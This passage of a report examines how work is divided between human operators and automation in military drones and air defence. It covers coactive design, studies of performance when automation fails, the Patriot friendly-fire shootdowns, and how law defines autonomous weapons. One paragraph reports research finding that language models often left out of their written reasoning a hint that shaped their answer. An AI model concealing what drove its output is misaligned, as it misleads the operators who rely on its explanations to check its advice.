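These requirements correct the chief weakness of NASA's method, because a team can rate each function with the questionnaire and then test whether the functions together make a workable job. However, the requirements can only test an allocation, not generate one. Feigh and Pritchett also want designers to settle the allocation before anyone creates the technologies and interfaces, yet they warn that many important attributes show up only in detailed simulation or actual operations. The companion paper, *Modeling human-automation function allocation*, addresses this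 conflict by modeling the team's work, so designers can try an allocation before the machine exists. What they learn is only as reliable as their model of the operator.

### Designing for dependence

Coactive design, which Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues published in 2014, starts from what person and machine need from each other. Bradshaw, who rejected the idea of autonomy as a "widget", had also worked on *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004), an earlier study of teams. It holds that people can act jointly only if each can predict the others' attitudes and actions. Two people carrying a table downstairs, for example, watch each other and adjust rather than each handling half the table alone.

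Johnson and colleagues require designers to provide three things.

- *Observability*: each partner can see the relevant parts of the other's state, and of what the other knows about the task and the surroundings.
- *Predictability*: each acts regularly enough for the other to rely on it when planning.
- *Directability*: each can influence what the other does.

All three apply in both directions. The operator must be able to see what the drone is doing, and the drone's software may also need to detect whether the operator is busy before it asks a question.

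Designers break a task into small parts and list the capacities each part requires. For each possible pairing of performer and helper, they record whether the performer can do the part reliably, can do it but may fail, needs help, or cannot do it. They also record whether the helper's assistance would be necessary, would make the work more reliable, would make it faster, or is not possible. Johnson and colleagues colour these entries from green to red, so a red cell with no possible helper shows a gap in the design. Wherever help would matter, the designers write requirements for what each partner must be able to see, predict and direct.

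When the operator and the machine are both fairly good at a task, designers using Fitts's list assign it to the better one and ignore the other's ability. Designers using coactive design involve both, since the weaker partner may notice the stronger one's mistakes.

Johnson's team at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition used the approach when it built the controls for a humanoid robot and won the simulated round of a Pentagon robotics contest in 2013. The win is encouraging but weak evidence for the method, because the competing teams also differed in their software and people.

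The table takes a lot of work to produce and keep current. One with 30 parts and four arrangements for each has 120 rows, and every entry is a judgement that a software update could make wrong. For weapons, the table is also limited because it records ability but not permission. Software that identified lorries with perfect reliability would be rated green throughout, so the designers would need a reason from outside the table to keep a person in the loop.

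### Two specifications for target identification

Target identification on the example drone is a good test of how much the choice of method matters. A team using the four-stage model might write the following specification for the search phase.

| Stage | What happens | Level of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Acquire information | The software zooms in on every marked object and photographs it | High |
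| Analyse it | The software compares the object with a library of vehicles and calculates its confidence | High |
| Decide | The software recommends one label and the operator chooses | Moderate |
| Act | The software records the label only after the operator accepts it | Moderate |

The team keeps the last two stages at a moderate level because half of the "military" labels may be wrong in a valley full of civilian lorries, and a wrong label could contribute to the death of a civilian driver. They would test the design by trying to make the software record a label without approval and checking that it never did.

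A team that used coactive design would break the same function into smaller parts.

| Part of the work | The software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| Get a clear view | Can do it, but fails when trees cover the object | Can help by choosing another angle |
| Match the shape to a type of vehicle | Can do it, but is wrong one time in ten | Can help by checking details such as the number of axles |
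| Judge whether the vehicle is in military use | Cannot do it, but can help by finding earlier pictures of it | Can do it, but may be wrong |
| Notice that a labelled vehicle has been confused with another | Can detect some breaks in the track | Can do it only when watching |

The designers would use the second row to require that the display show the photograph, the features the software matched and the next most likely label. The first row gives them a requirement for directability, which is that the operator must be able to send the drone round for another view before answering. Predictability requires that the operator know in advance that the software does badly under trees, and that the software never replace an accepted label without an alert. The third row adds a function that the four-stage team did not specify, a search of old pictures to find out where the lorry came from.

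A contractor could satisfy the four-stage specification with a screen that displayed "military lorry, 90%" above two buttons. That product would fail the coactive specification, because an operator who doubted the label could not investigate it. But if the software became reliable enough, the coactive table alone would allow the contractor to let the software record labels by itself. The four-stage specification would prevent this because it fixes who has to approve.

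The coactive version also has to send more data. If the drone marks 60 objects and sends two extra half-megabyte pictures of each, the additional 60 megabytes take eight minutes to send over a one-megabit-per-second link, and jamming could make this impossible. A sensible contract would combine the approval rule from the first specification with the display and control requirements from the second. It would also state what the operator should do if the extra pictures do not arrive, such as treat the vehicle as unidentified.

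### Allocation with AI decision aids

Recent decision aids do more of the section leader's and the commander's work, as the Defense Science Board had hoped. In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments in Nevada, called DASH, in which crews that direct air battles worked with software from several companies. The organisers tested one decision function at a time. In one experiment the software proposed which aircraft and weapons to send against which targets, and the crews judged the proposals. The Air Force reported that the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds. In a briefing that September, it acknowledged that some of the plans were unworkable.

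Such speed moves the work from devising plans to checking them. If software offers 30 plans in ten seconds and an officer needs two minutes to check each, the checks take an hour. The officer will look at only the first few, so the ranking largely determines which plan is chosen. Feigh and Pritchett's second requirement applies here, because the officer can check any one plan but not all of them. Designers could instead divide the checking. Separate software with fixed rules could reject plans that exceed an aircraft's range or fuel, and the officer could spend the time on what each attack is meant to achieve and whom it might harm.

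Emelia Probasco, Helen Toner and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined these aids in a 2025 report on AI for military decision-making. They called for clear limits on the situations in which officers use a system, and for training that prepares officers for its failures. Such limits can make the division of functions depend on the environment. For example, an aid might rank targets in a desert campaign like the one that supplied its data, but only display them in a city.

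General-purpose language models pose a problem that the older methods did not have to address. NASA's questionnaire uses a fixed list of functions, each with its own level of automation. An officer with a general-purpose assistant can ask it to summarise reports, then compare two plans, then recommend one, raising the level of automation twice in a minute without anyone approving the change. Designers can restrict the assistant by function, allowing summaries and blocking target recommendations, but an officer may get much the same result by asking for a summary of "the most urgent threats". Reviewers could at least use a log of the questions to see how officers had divided the work in practice.

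Observability is also harder with a language model, because its fluent explanation of its advice may leave out what influenced the answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, gave models questions that contained a hint and looked at cases in which the model used it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. Newer models have replaced both, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products, but a designer should not assume that an explanation is complete because it is clear. For the example drone, a photograph of the lorry with the matched features outlined is safer than a paragraph about why it is probably military, because the operator can check features such as the number of axles.

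## What happens to performance when more functions pass to the machine?

Every method of dividing work between an operator and a machine assumes that designers can predict how a change in the division will affect their joint performance. Researchers have tested that assumption since about 1990, often by varying the *degree of automation*, meaning how much of the work passes to the machine and how late a stage that work reaches. If a higher degree reliably changes how well people perform, a commander can use an autonomy rating to anticipate that change, and not only to describe the equipment.

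### Eighteen experiments

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task. They ranked the systems within each experiment by three rules, based on the four stages of acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Other things being equal, a system ranked as more automated if it did more of the work at one stage, if its automation reached a later stage, or both.

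For the example drone, software that only marks warm objects has the lowest degree of automation. Software that also labels them ranks higher, and software that also recommends which one to attack ranks higher still. The rules cannot rank a system that does most of the analysis but recommends nothing against one that does little analysis but recommends a target. None of the 18 experiments made such a comparison.

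Because these are only ranks, Onnasch and her co-authors used Kendall's tau, which measures the correlation between rankings. They compared every pair of conditions to see whether the more automated one also ranked higher on the result. Tau is 1 if all the pairs agree and −1 if all disagree. Three degrees of automation give three pairs, so two agreements and one disagreement produce a tau of (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33. They treated two conditions as tied unless the original experiment had found a statistically significant difference, and then averaged tau across the experiments.

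| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Mean tau | As automation increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task, automation working | 16 | 0.51 | Performance improved |
| Main task, after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 | Performance got worse |
| Other tasks done at the same time, automation working | 8 | 0.29 | Performance improved in three experiments and did not change in five |
| Workload, as the operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 | Results were mixed, with a slight fall on average |
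| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Awareness fell in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two |

More automation helps operators while it works but leaves them worse off when it fails. Wickens and his colleagues call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. Onnasch and her colleagues found no intermediate level of automation that gives operators the benefit without the risk, and they doubted the common advice that a medium level is best.

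The averages don't measure the size of an effect. An experiment can score 1 whether automation made operators 2% or 50% faster. An experiment too small to detect a real difference scores 0, as if there were no difference.

The workload result is also weaker than reported. Onnasch and her co-authors give a p-value of 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, but their test statistic, −1.284 from 12 experiments, corresponds to a one-tailed p-value of about 0.11. Studies of partly automated cars have also been inconsistent. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that drivers in some of them had about the same workload as in manual driving. Buyers should therefore be cautious about assuming that more automation leaves an operator with attention to spare.

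### From analysing to choosing

Onnasch and her co-authors then looked separately at six experiments in which the more automated system went beyond gathering and analysing information and also chose or recommended an action. In these six, the correlation with routine performance rose to 0.68, and the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90, which is close to the worst possible.

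Their explanation is that people who choose actions themselves keep track of the situation as a by-product. Suppose one operator of the example drone receives labelled lorries and decides which to attack, while another receives a recommended target and accepts or rejects it. If the software fails after half an hour, the first operator knows the valley fairly well from comparing lorries, while the second has mostly been answering yes or no. Onnasch and her co-authors advise that people keep at least some part in deciding and acting where taking over after a failure is a serious concern.

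The advice is plausible, but the figure of −0.90 rests on very little evidence. Judging by the meta-analysis's table of results, only two of the six experiments measured how people performed the main task after a breakdown, and the same three researchers ran both. They also looked for the boundary after they had seen the data. It is a good hypothesis, but the evidence is too weak to write it into a weapons requirement as an established law.

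*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) reports a similar result for simulated weapon release. In the partly automated condition, the computer located and identified the target, and the pilot controlled the release. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task in this condition than under full automation. Tracking error was highest under manual control. The result favours leaving the release to a person, but a faster response on a monitoring task does not show that the pilot would have caught a wrong identification.

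### Operators in nuclear control rooms

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study how operators run nuclear power plants, doubted that the results would hold for professionals with realistic equipment. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they reanalysed four older studies that used plant simulators.

In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators who had never used such a system helped when something failed. These conditions should have been ideal for making operators lose track of events. The researchers searched the performance data, videos and interviews for such cases and found 17 probable ones. After experts had examined these, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred.

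The 1998 study is the most awkward for anyone who wants to measure autonomy. Three experts had sorted six realistic scenarios into high and low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm the sorting from the simulator's records by counting how often the automatic controllers and safety devices acted, how long they ran, and how often a person stepped in. They could not reproduce the experts' sorting, because almost any classification of a scenario was possible depending on which count they used.

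The other two studies, both from 2002, tested software that helps operators follow written procedures. In the first, automation made routine work more efficient, but the researchers detected no effect on workload, awareness or the handling of failures. The sample was tiny. The published statistics imply about six people if everyone worked at every level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning's slides describe the participants in one place as mostly engineers and in another as licensed operators.

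The second study used licensed crews and four levels of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) later published it in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* as a direct test of the lumberjack effect. They found no effect of automation level on workload or on how well crews handled failures. Situation awareness rose with automation, contrary to the lumberjack model's prediction of a decline, although the overall difference was only just significant.

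As automation increased, operators reported more difficulty from being out of the loop and poorer cooperation with the software. These effects were fairly large. The level of automation accounted for about 20% of the relevant variation in the first rating and 41% in the second.

### The dispute over the evidence

The argument began with the replies to Kaber's 2018 review of levels of automation, including Endsley's defence, two years before the last of these studies appeared in print. Kaber accepted that individual experiments conflicted. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he still wanted to keep the models because they are handy and designers have nothing better, and he wanted to make them more detailed.

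Jamieson and Skraaning replied that more detail would not fix a faulty concept. Only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis had used participants other than students, and their results were mixed. More automation improved routine performance for airline pilots in a full simulator, worsened it for Air Force personnel on a drone-routing task, and had no significant effect in the other two experiments.

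That is a fair complaint about how widely the meta-analysis applies. But only one of the four experiments with professionals, a study of air traffic controllers, tested performance on the main task after the automation failed. The four therefore provide almost no evidence about performance after a failure, which is the half of the lumberjack effect that matters most for weapons. They were also small. Endsley has since pointed out that the drone-routing study had six participants and that another drone study had three in each condition.

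Jamieson and Skraaning also cited airlines that had given up on levels of automation. According to a US aviation report, several airlines had written a strict hierarchy of levels into their policies. But pilots could combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in many ways, and these combinations did not fit a single order, so the airlines rewrote the policies. A separate rating for each feature would have avoided the problem.

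In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) argued that researchers could make the trade-off model more useful to designers by simplifying it in some respects and elaborating it in others. When the control-room experiment came out, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues raised five objections to it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*.

- What failed in the experiment was a valve in the plant. The procedure software, whose degree of automation the researchers had varied, kept working.
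- The test of situation awareness asked operators which measurements were important, when it should have asked what the measurements were.
- Jamieson and Skraaning gave too little weight to the operators' own ratings, which fitted the lumberjack effect.
- Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference.
- The experiment had no measure of routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine and failure.

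Endsley accepted the other four objections but rejected the one about the valve, which is the most interesting. She thought that such faults were typical of real automation failures. The example drone can suffer both equipment faults and errors by its automation. If its engine overheats, software that diagnoses faults should help the operator, and more automation may help more. But if the software identifies a bread lorry as a missile carrier, the automation has caused the problem. An experiment on equipment faults cannot settle what happens when the automation itself is wrong.

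The objections about the missing measure of routine performance and the small number of crews seem to me harder to answer than the rest. They prevent the experiment from refuting the lumberjack effect, but they are not evidence for the effect. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each objection and kept their sceptical conclusion. Wickens and his colleagues conceded that it was still unclear whether the effect holds in complex work.

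### One operator and several drones

Some of the experiments closest to military practice put one person in charge of several simulated aircraft. In 2002 Heath Ruff, Sundaram Narayanan and Mark Draper had 12 people control one, two or four drones in a search for targets. The participants flew the drones manually, approved what the software proposed (level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale), or let the software act unless they objected (level 6). Approving proposals had clear advantages over both manual control and level 6, so performance did not simply rise with automation.

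Three years later Stephen Dixon, Wickens and Dervon Chang tested 36 licensed pilots with one or two drones. An autopilot improved the pilots' navigation and also their search for targets, which it did not automate. Sound alerts for aircraft faults also helped. Both aids took over work that competed with the judgements the pilots still had to make.

Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell (2007) tested active-duty military personnel. The participants tended to do worse when the software acted unless they vetoed it, particularly when many events forced a change of plan. With three people in each condition, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), but it agrees with the 2002 result.

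These experiments are more consistent with a drop in performance when the machine goes from helping to choosing than with a smooth decline. They also show a gap in the fan-out calculation, which estimates how many robots one person can run from the time each needs but ignores how the operator spends that time. Two designs could both need three minutes of attention per drone, one for approving each plan and the other for catching the bad ones. They would have the same fan-out, but they might produce different numbers of errors.

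### The people behind a patrol

Console operators are a small part of the workforce, so an experiment on one operator cannot show whether a military service will need fewer staff. The Defense Science Board's 2012 figures for the Predator, up to 170 people per patrol and 30% more analysts, are now historical because the US Air Force retired the aircraft in 2018.

The figures are still a useful reminder to count analysts as well as pilots. Suppose a unit with 50 analysts automates flight and needs ten fewer pilots. If the aircraft then stay up longer and carry better cameras, raising the need for analysts by 30%, the unit would need 15 more analysts. It would have five more staff overall and a higher wage bill, even though its aircraft would be rated as more autonomous.

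The figures show that how much labour automation saves depends on which function the service automates and on whether it uses the saving to fly more. Software that sorted the video, for example, might have cut the number of analysts.

### Patriot in 2003

The military case that researchers cite most often is from 2003, when Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes what led to the shootdowns.

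Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which a person must authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless a person stops it. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where very little else flies. Patriot works in lower, more crowded air, where it can easily misidentify objects. Early studies that Hawley took part in advised against using the automatic mode on ordinary aircraft.

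In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used the Patriot air defense system's automatic mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to manage each step. The Army was pleased with the results. It then gave its crews less training, staffed them with less experienced people, and taught them to trust the system. Hawley warned of trouble in a 1992 paper. Twelve years later, a member of the Army team investigating Patriot's 2003 friendly-fire shootdowns told Hawley that he had predicted everything that happened.

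The loss of the F/A-18 shows how a person can be in the loop without deciding to fire. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before each shot, so they left the system in automatic mode and put the launchers on standby. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a missile, found the F/A-18 and destroyed it.

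Hawley counts two friendly-fire incidents in 11 engagements. He blames them on naive trust, poor preparation and a failure to see that supervising a machine is a different job from operating one. The general who requested the laboratory's inquiry wanted to know how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, he also worried that crews did not take in what their displays showed. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is, in effect, fully automated.

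Ding (2024) instead attributes the computer malfunction to a gap between the Army's users and the contractors who wrote the software, and argues that a better organisational culture in the Army could not have prevented it. Ding does not deny that people made mistakes, but traces the risk to choices that procurement officials and contractors had made long before.

The two accounts are largely compatible. Software created the false track, and better contact with users might have removed the fault. But somebody still had to question the track, and the Army had trained its crews not to. The "ready" order supports both accounts, since either a clearer display or a better-trained officer could have stopped the launch.

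The Patriot case suggests a lumberjack effect but does not establish one. Highly automated equipment worked, people came to rely on it, and they failed to step in when it was wrong. But nobody ran the same war with every battery in semi-automatic mode for comparison, and the training, the software and the crowded sky would also have affected the result. A semi-automatic Patriot might have spared both aircraft but let a ballistic missile through. Hawley himself accepts a high level of automation against large missile attacks, where crews who approved each shot could not keep up.

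Other systems have failed when people had more control. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, a cruiser with the Aegis air-defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's computers recorded the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* reports that in December 2024 a US Navy ship mistook an American Super Hornet over the Red Sea for a Houthi missile and shot it down, though both crew members ejected safely. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis as a case study in how an organisation's policies and procedures shape its reliance on machines. If that is right, a rating of the equipment alone will not predict such errors well.

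### From the simulator to combat

Automation fails far too often in laboratory experiments to be realistic. A student who checks 100 labels, ten of them wrong, soon learns to be careful. If the example drone's software makes one serious error in 5,000 labels in service and its operator checks 40 a day, the operator will meet an error about once every four months, after thousands of correct labels. The experiments therefore probably understate the danger that operators will miss errors.

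Training, by contrast, can give a professional crew an advantage over a student working alone. The crew may know from experience that the software does badly under trees, and its members may divide the checking among themselves. Hawley's account suggests that armed forces should not take this advantage for granted, because Patriot crews did not stay in their posts long enough to become expert.

An enemy also changes the pattern of errors. Failures in an experiment usually come at random, but an opponent who learns that a tarpaulin and two poles fool the drone's software can cause 20 errors of the same kind in one night, at the worst moment. Hardly any of the evidence from students or power plants covers errors that an enemy causes deliberately.

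Armed forces could run better tests, but they would need many people. Suppose crews wrongly approve 10% of false targets when the software only analyses, and 30% when it also recommends. Researchers would need about 60 crews in each condition, each tested once, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. They could use fewer crews and test each one several times, but a crew that has just caught one false target will be looking for the next. The same problem affects the control-room experiment, in which every scenario contained a stuck valve.

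The US Air Force's DASH experiments had the right participants, but their best-known result, recommendations in under ten seconds, measures only the software's routine speed. To measure the other half of the trade-off, how crews perform when the software is wrong, the organisers would have to insert plausible but bad recommendations, count how many the crews accepted, and compare the results with those of crews who received only the analysis and drew up their own plans.

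Until someone publishes such results, designers can reasonably use the degree of automation to decide where to look for problems, but it is a poor basis for predicting how large those problems will be. A buyer who is told that a drone's new targeting aid makes operators 40% faster should ask how the same operators performed when the aid was wrong.

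## Which functions count when law and policy define an autonomous weapon?

A lawyer must first settle whether a rule on autonomous weapons applies to a particular drone. Most governments and campaign groups decide this by looking only at the critical functions, which are selecting and engaging targets. They don't use an overall level of autonomy, and they ignore whether the machine also flies, navigates or lands by itself.

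### Selecting and engaging

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, was using the term "critical functions" by 2014. It considers a weapon autonomous if, once a person has activated it, the weapon selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Such a weapon compares sensor data with a target profile, a general description such as the shape and heat of a tank. The person who activates it therefore does not know exactly what it will strike, or when.

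Lundgren and Wood take the 2023 version of US Directive 3000.09 as their model of what they call the "standard view" of autonomous weapons. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version applied the same test but had "a human operator" instead of "an operator". *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* identifies the 2012 version as the origin of the most common definition.

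The definition includes weapons that an operator can override, as long as they could attack without the operator's input. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A homing missile that locks on after launch can still be semi-autonomous if its crew fire it so that the target it is likely to find is the chosen one.

Senior Pentagon officials must review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces field them. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks. All of these weapons, including the exempt ones, must allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

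The example drone is semi-autonomous under the directive because its operator accepts each label and releases the missile. If an update let the drone choose a lorry and fire unless the operator objected within ten seconds, it would be an autonomous weapon, even though it would fly, navigate and search as before.

### What the UN experts agreed

The governmental experts who discuss lethal autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons finished a three-year programme in September 2026. The group's chair counted 30 days of formal talks, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. The experts adopted their report by consensus, officially on 4 September but actually early the next morning.

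Paragraph 25 of the report contains the characterisation, a word that commits states to less than "definition" would. As Lundgren and Wood report it, a lethal autonomous weapon is a system that can identify, select and engage a target, and kill somebody by doing so, without its operator intervening. Before the adoption, the chair put two understandings of the paragraph on record, which appear in a United Nations transcript of the session.

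First, the paragraph covers whatever a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The group considered proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function but did not adopt them. So if an anti-missile gun could also shoot down a crewed aircraft, a state cannot exclude it on the grounds that its makers meant it for missiles.

The second understanding is about how much choice people can leave to the machine. If officers tell a drone to attack any military lorry in a valley, they have set only a category and the drone determines which lorries to hit, so it meets the characterisation. The chair contrasted this with a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation, that the people planning the attack have determined themselves. This implies that a drone sent against six lorries its operators have watched all morning does not meet the characterisation. Directive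 3000.09 makes much the same distinction.

The distinction is reasonable but may be hard to apply. If the six lorries drive into a depot with 30 others of the same type, the drone has to work out which six to attack. Who dies then depends on which lorries the drone selects, even though people chose the original group.

In another United Nations transcript, Nigeria's delegate supported the paragraph as clear, functional and neutral about technology. This neutrality is an advantage in a treaty text because diplomats do not have to rewrite the paragraph whenever the software changes. A weapon can fall within the characterisation whether it uses a neural network or a few fixed rules.

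States agreed less on the rules that should apply to such weapons. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and restricts systems that cannot comply. But Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on changes that weakened the report. These changes removed ethical considerations and references to design and development, and narrowed the scope from all international law to the law of war.

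The final text also lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, which negotiators had been arguing about for months. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that early in 2026 some participants complained that agreed language on predictability and reliability was missing from the draft. That language was back by August, and ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) praised a requirement that a weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions be adequately predictable and reliable. Testers could have used that requirement to define measurements for each function, so its removal makes the report less useful to engineers as well as to campaigners.

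States also read the remaining text differently, which fits "Consensus Without Agreement?", the subtitle of EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on an international-law blog. Turkey's delegate said that the characterisation was only descriptive, and that the references to human control neither created a new legal standard nor required constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Russia saw no convincing case for additional restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of control. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

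### What the Review Conference did with the report

The experts had recommended that the convention's Review Conference endorse their elements and decide how to continue the work. Before the conference met, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a legally binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying a Reuters report, says that around 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The proposal failed because the convention works by consensus.

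The conference ended early on 21 November 2026 with a compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should be a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement". The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument, and noted that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before.

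Paragraph 25 is the most widely accepted description of a lethal autonomous weapon, but it is not binding, and states can still change it. The GGE on LAWS's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), allowed for later modification and for the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems". Turkey's statement indicates that the adopted version also leaves room for future understandings.

### Definitions with a higher threshold

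Some definitions require a machine to do much more than select and engage targets. British doctrine in 2017 reserved "autonomous" for systems that understand higher-level intent. It also stated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. The Royal Navy already had the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can detect, track and fire at incoming missiles by itself. Because the Phalanx does not understand intent, Britain could have it and still truthfully say it had no fully autonomous weapons. New doctrine replaced the 2017 text in 2022. Lundgren and Wood describe its definition as less strict, though still narrower than the standard view. The new doctrine repeats the denial for armed aircraft.

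A high threshold lets diplomats concentrate on machines that would raise new problems, because it excludes systems such as the automatic guns that navies have used against missiles for decades with relatively little controversy. But the British definition based its threshold on the machine's understanding, which nobody knows how to test. It would also have excluded the Harpy, which selects the radar it attacks.

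Taddeo and Blanchard's 2022 definition, which Lundgren and Wood quote in full, runs to well over 100 words. Its main conditions are that:

- the weapon is an artificial agent that can change its own internal states to reach a goal in a changing environment;
- it may also be able to change the rules by which it moves from one state to another;
- somebody deploys it to exert kinetic force against a physical object or a person;
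- it can identify, select or attack the target without another agent's intervention.

Lundgren and Wood object that true agency implies responsibility, which no machine has, so the definition covers only weapons found in science fiction. They also argue that a weapon that rewrote its own rules in the field would fail the legal review that Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires. Every autonomous weapon would then be illegal by definition, which would settle the debate in advance.

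These objections are only partly fair. Taddeo and Blanchard write that a weapon "may" be able to change its rules, so learning is optional. The requirement that it change its internal state is also modest, since a missile does so whenever it updates its estimate of a target's position. Their definition is broader than the Pentagon's in one respect, because they write "identify, select *or* attack". Read literally, it could cover an armed drone that identified lorries by itself, even if a person fired every missile.

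Lundgren and Wood's argument about purpose is stronger. If a weapon is autonomous only when somebody deploys it to use force, a missile-armed drone on a reconnaissance flight is not an autonomous weapon but becomes one when its supervisors switch it to "reconnaissance and strike". The UN group avoided this problem by relying on a weapon's capability instead of its purpose.

The threshold also matters in contracts. In February 2026, a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic was partly about the phrase "fully autonomous weapons". Anthropic would not allow its models to be used in them, while the Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described such weapons as those that take people out of the loop entirely and automate the selection and engagement of targets. His description is narrower than the definition in Directive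 3000.09. A weapon that fires unless its supervisor objects is autonomous under the directive, but a contractor could argue that it is not "fully" autonomous because a person is still on the loop. A contract that uses the phrase should state whether it covers weapons that a person can veto.

### Old guns, landmines and lists of targets

A definition based on critical functions covers some very old weapons but not some very new software. The table applies two of the definitions to six cases. The entries follow from the definitions' wording and are open to argument, especially those for the landmine.

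| System | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | UN experts' paragraph 25 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun in automatic mode | Autonomous, with a supervisor | Inside, if it is capable of killing someone |
| Landmine with a pressure plate | Fits the definition, but the directive does not apply to mines | Doubtful, because it can hardly "identify" anything |
| Harpy | Autonomous | Inside |
| Example drone | Semi-autonomous | Outside |
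| Example drone, altered to fire unless the operator objects | Autonomous, with a supervisor | Inside |
| Software that nominates targets for a person to approve | Outside | Outside |

The Phalanx entered American service in 1980, and a land version called C-RAM protects bases from rockets and mortar shells. Lundgren and Wood argue that the UN wording is far too broad because even a system designed only to hit objects is capable of causing death, for instance when debris falls on a town. The wording is broad, but this is less of a problem in a definition than in a ban, because a treaty could define the Phalanx as autonomous and still permit it, much as the Pentagon exempts some defensive weapons from senior review.

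The Pentagon uses the same technique for mines, which it leaves out of the directive's scope although they meet its definition. Other treaties already regulate them. The alternative is to change the definition to exclude mines, for example by requiring that a weapon identify its target. But a naval mine that listens for a particular class of ship plainly identifies its target, so this requirement would not exclude it.

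Lundgren and Wood also note that a combat dog or a soldier can select and engage a target without further intervention. In another of their cases, a chatbot that picks out foreign users and sends them propaganda selects targets and, in a sense, engages them. Officials are unlikely to apply a weapons treaty to a dog, but the chatbot case suggests that "engage" needs a definition too.

Target-nomination software is the most serious omission. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer told the magazine that he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it. The Israeli military disputed the account and said its analysts examine targets independently. If the report is accurate, software did most of the identifying. Even so, no weapon involved would count as autonomous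 under either definition in the table, because a person approved each target and other people carried out the strikes.

An officer who spends 20 seconds on each target could approve 180 in an hour, while a Phalanx in automatic mode may fire at a handful of missiles in a year. A rule that applies only to weapons with autonomous critical functions would cover the Phalanx but not the software that produces the target list, although errors in the list could kill far more people. The law still requires commanders to distinguish civilians from combatants and take precautions in every attack, so the software would be exempt only from the additional rules that states might write for autonomous weapons.

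Widening the definition to include any software that influences the choice of target would also cover radar displays, databases and possibly spreadsheets. It is probably better to regulate software that nominates targets separately, with requirements such as a minimum time for each check or a record of how often officers reject its proposals.

### Limits on time, area and target

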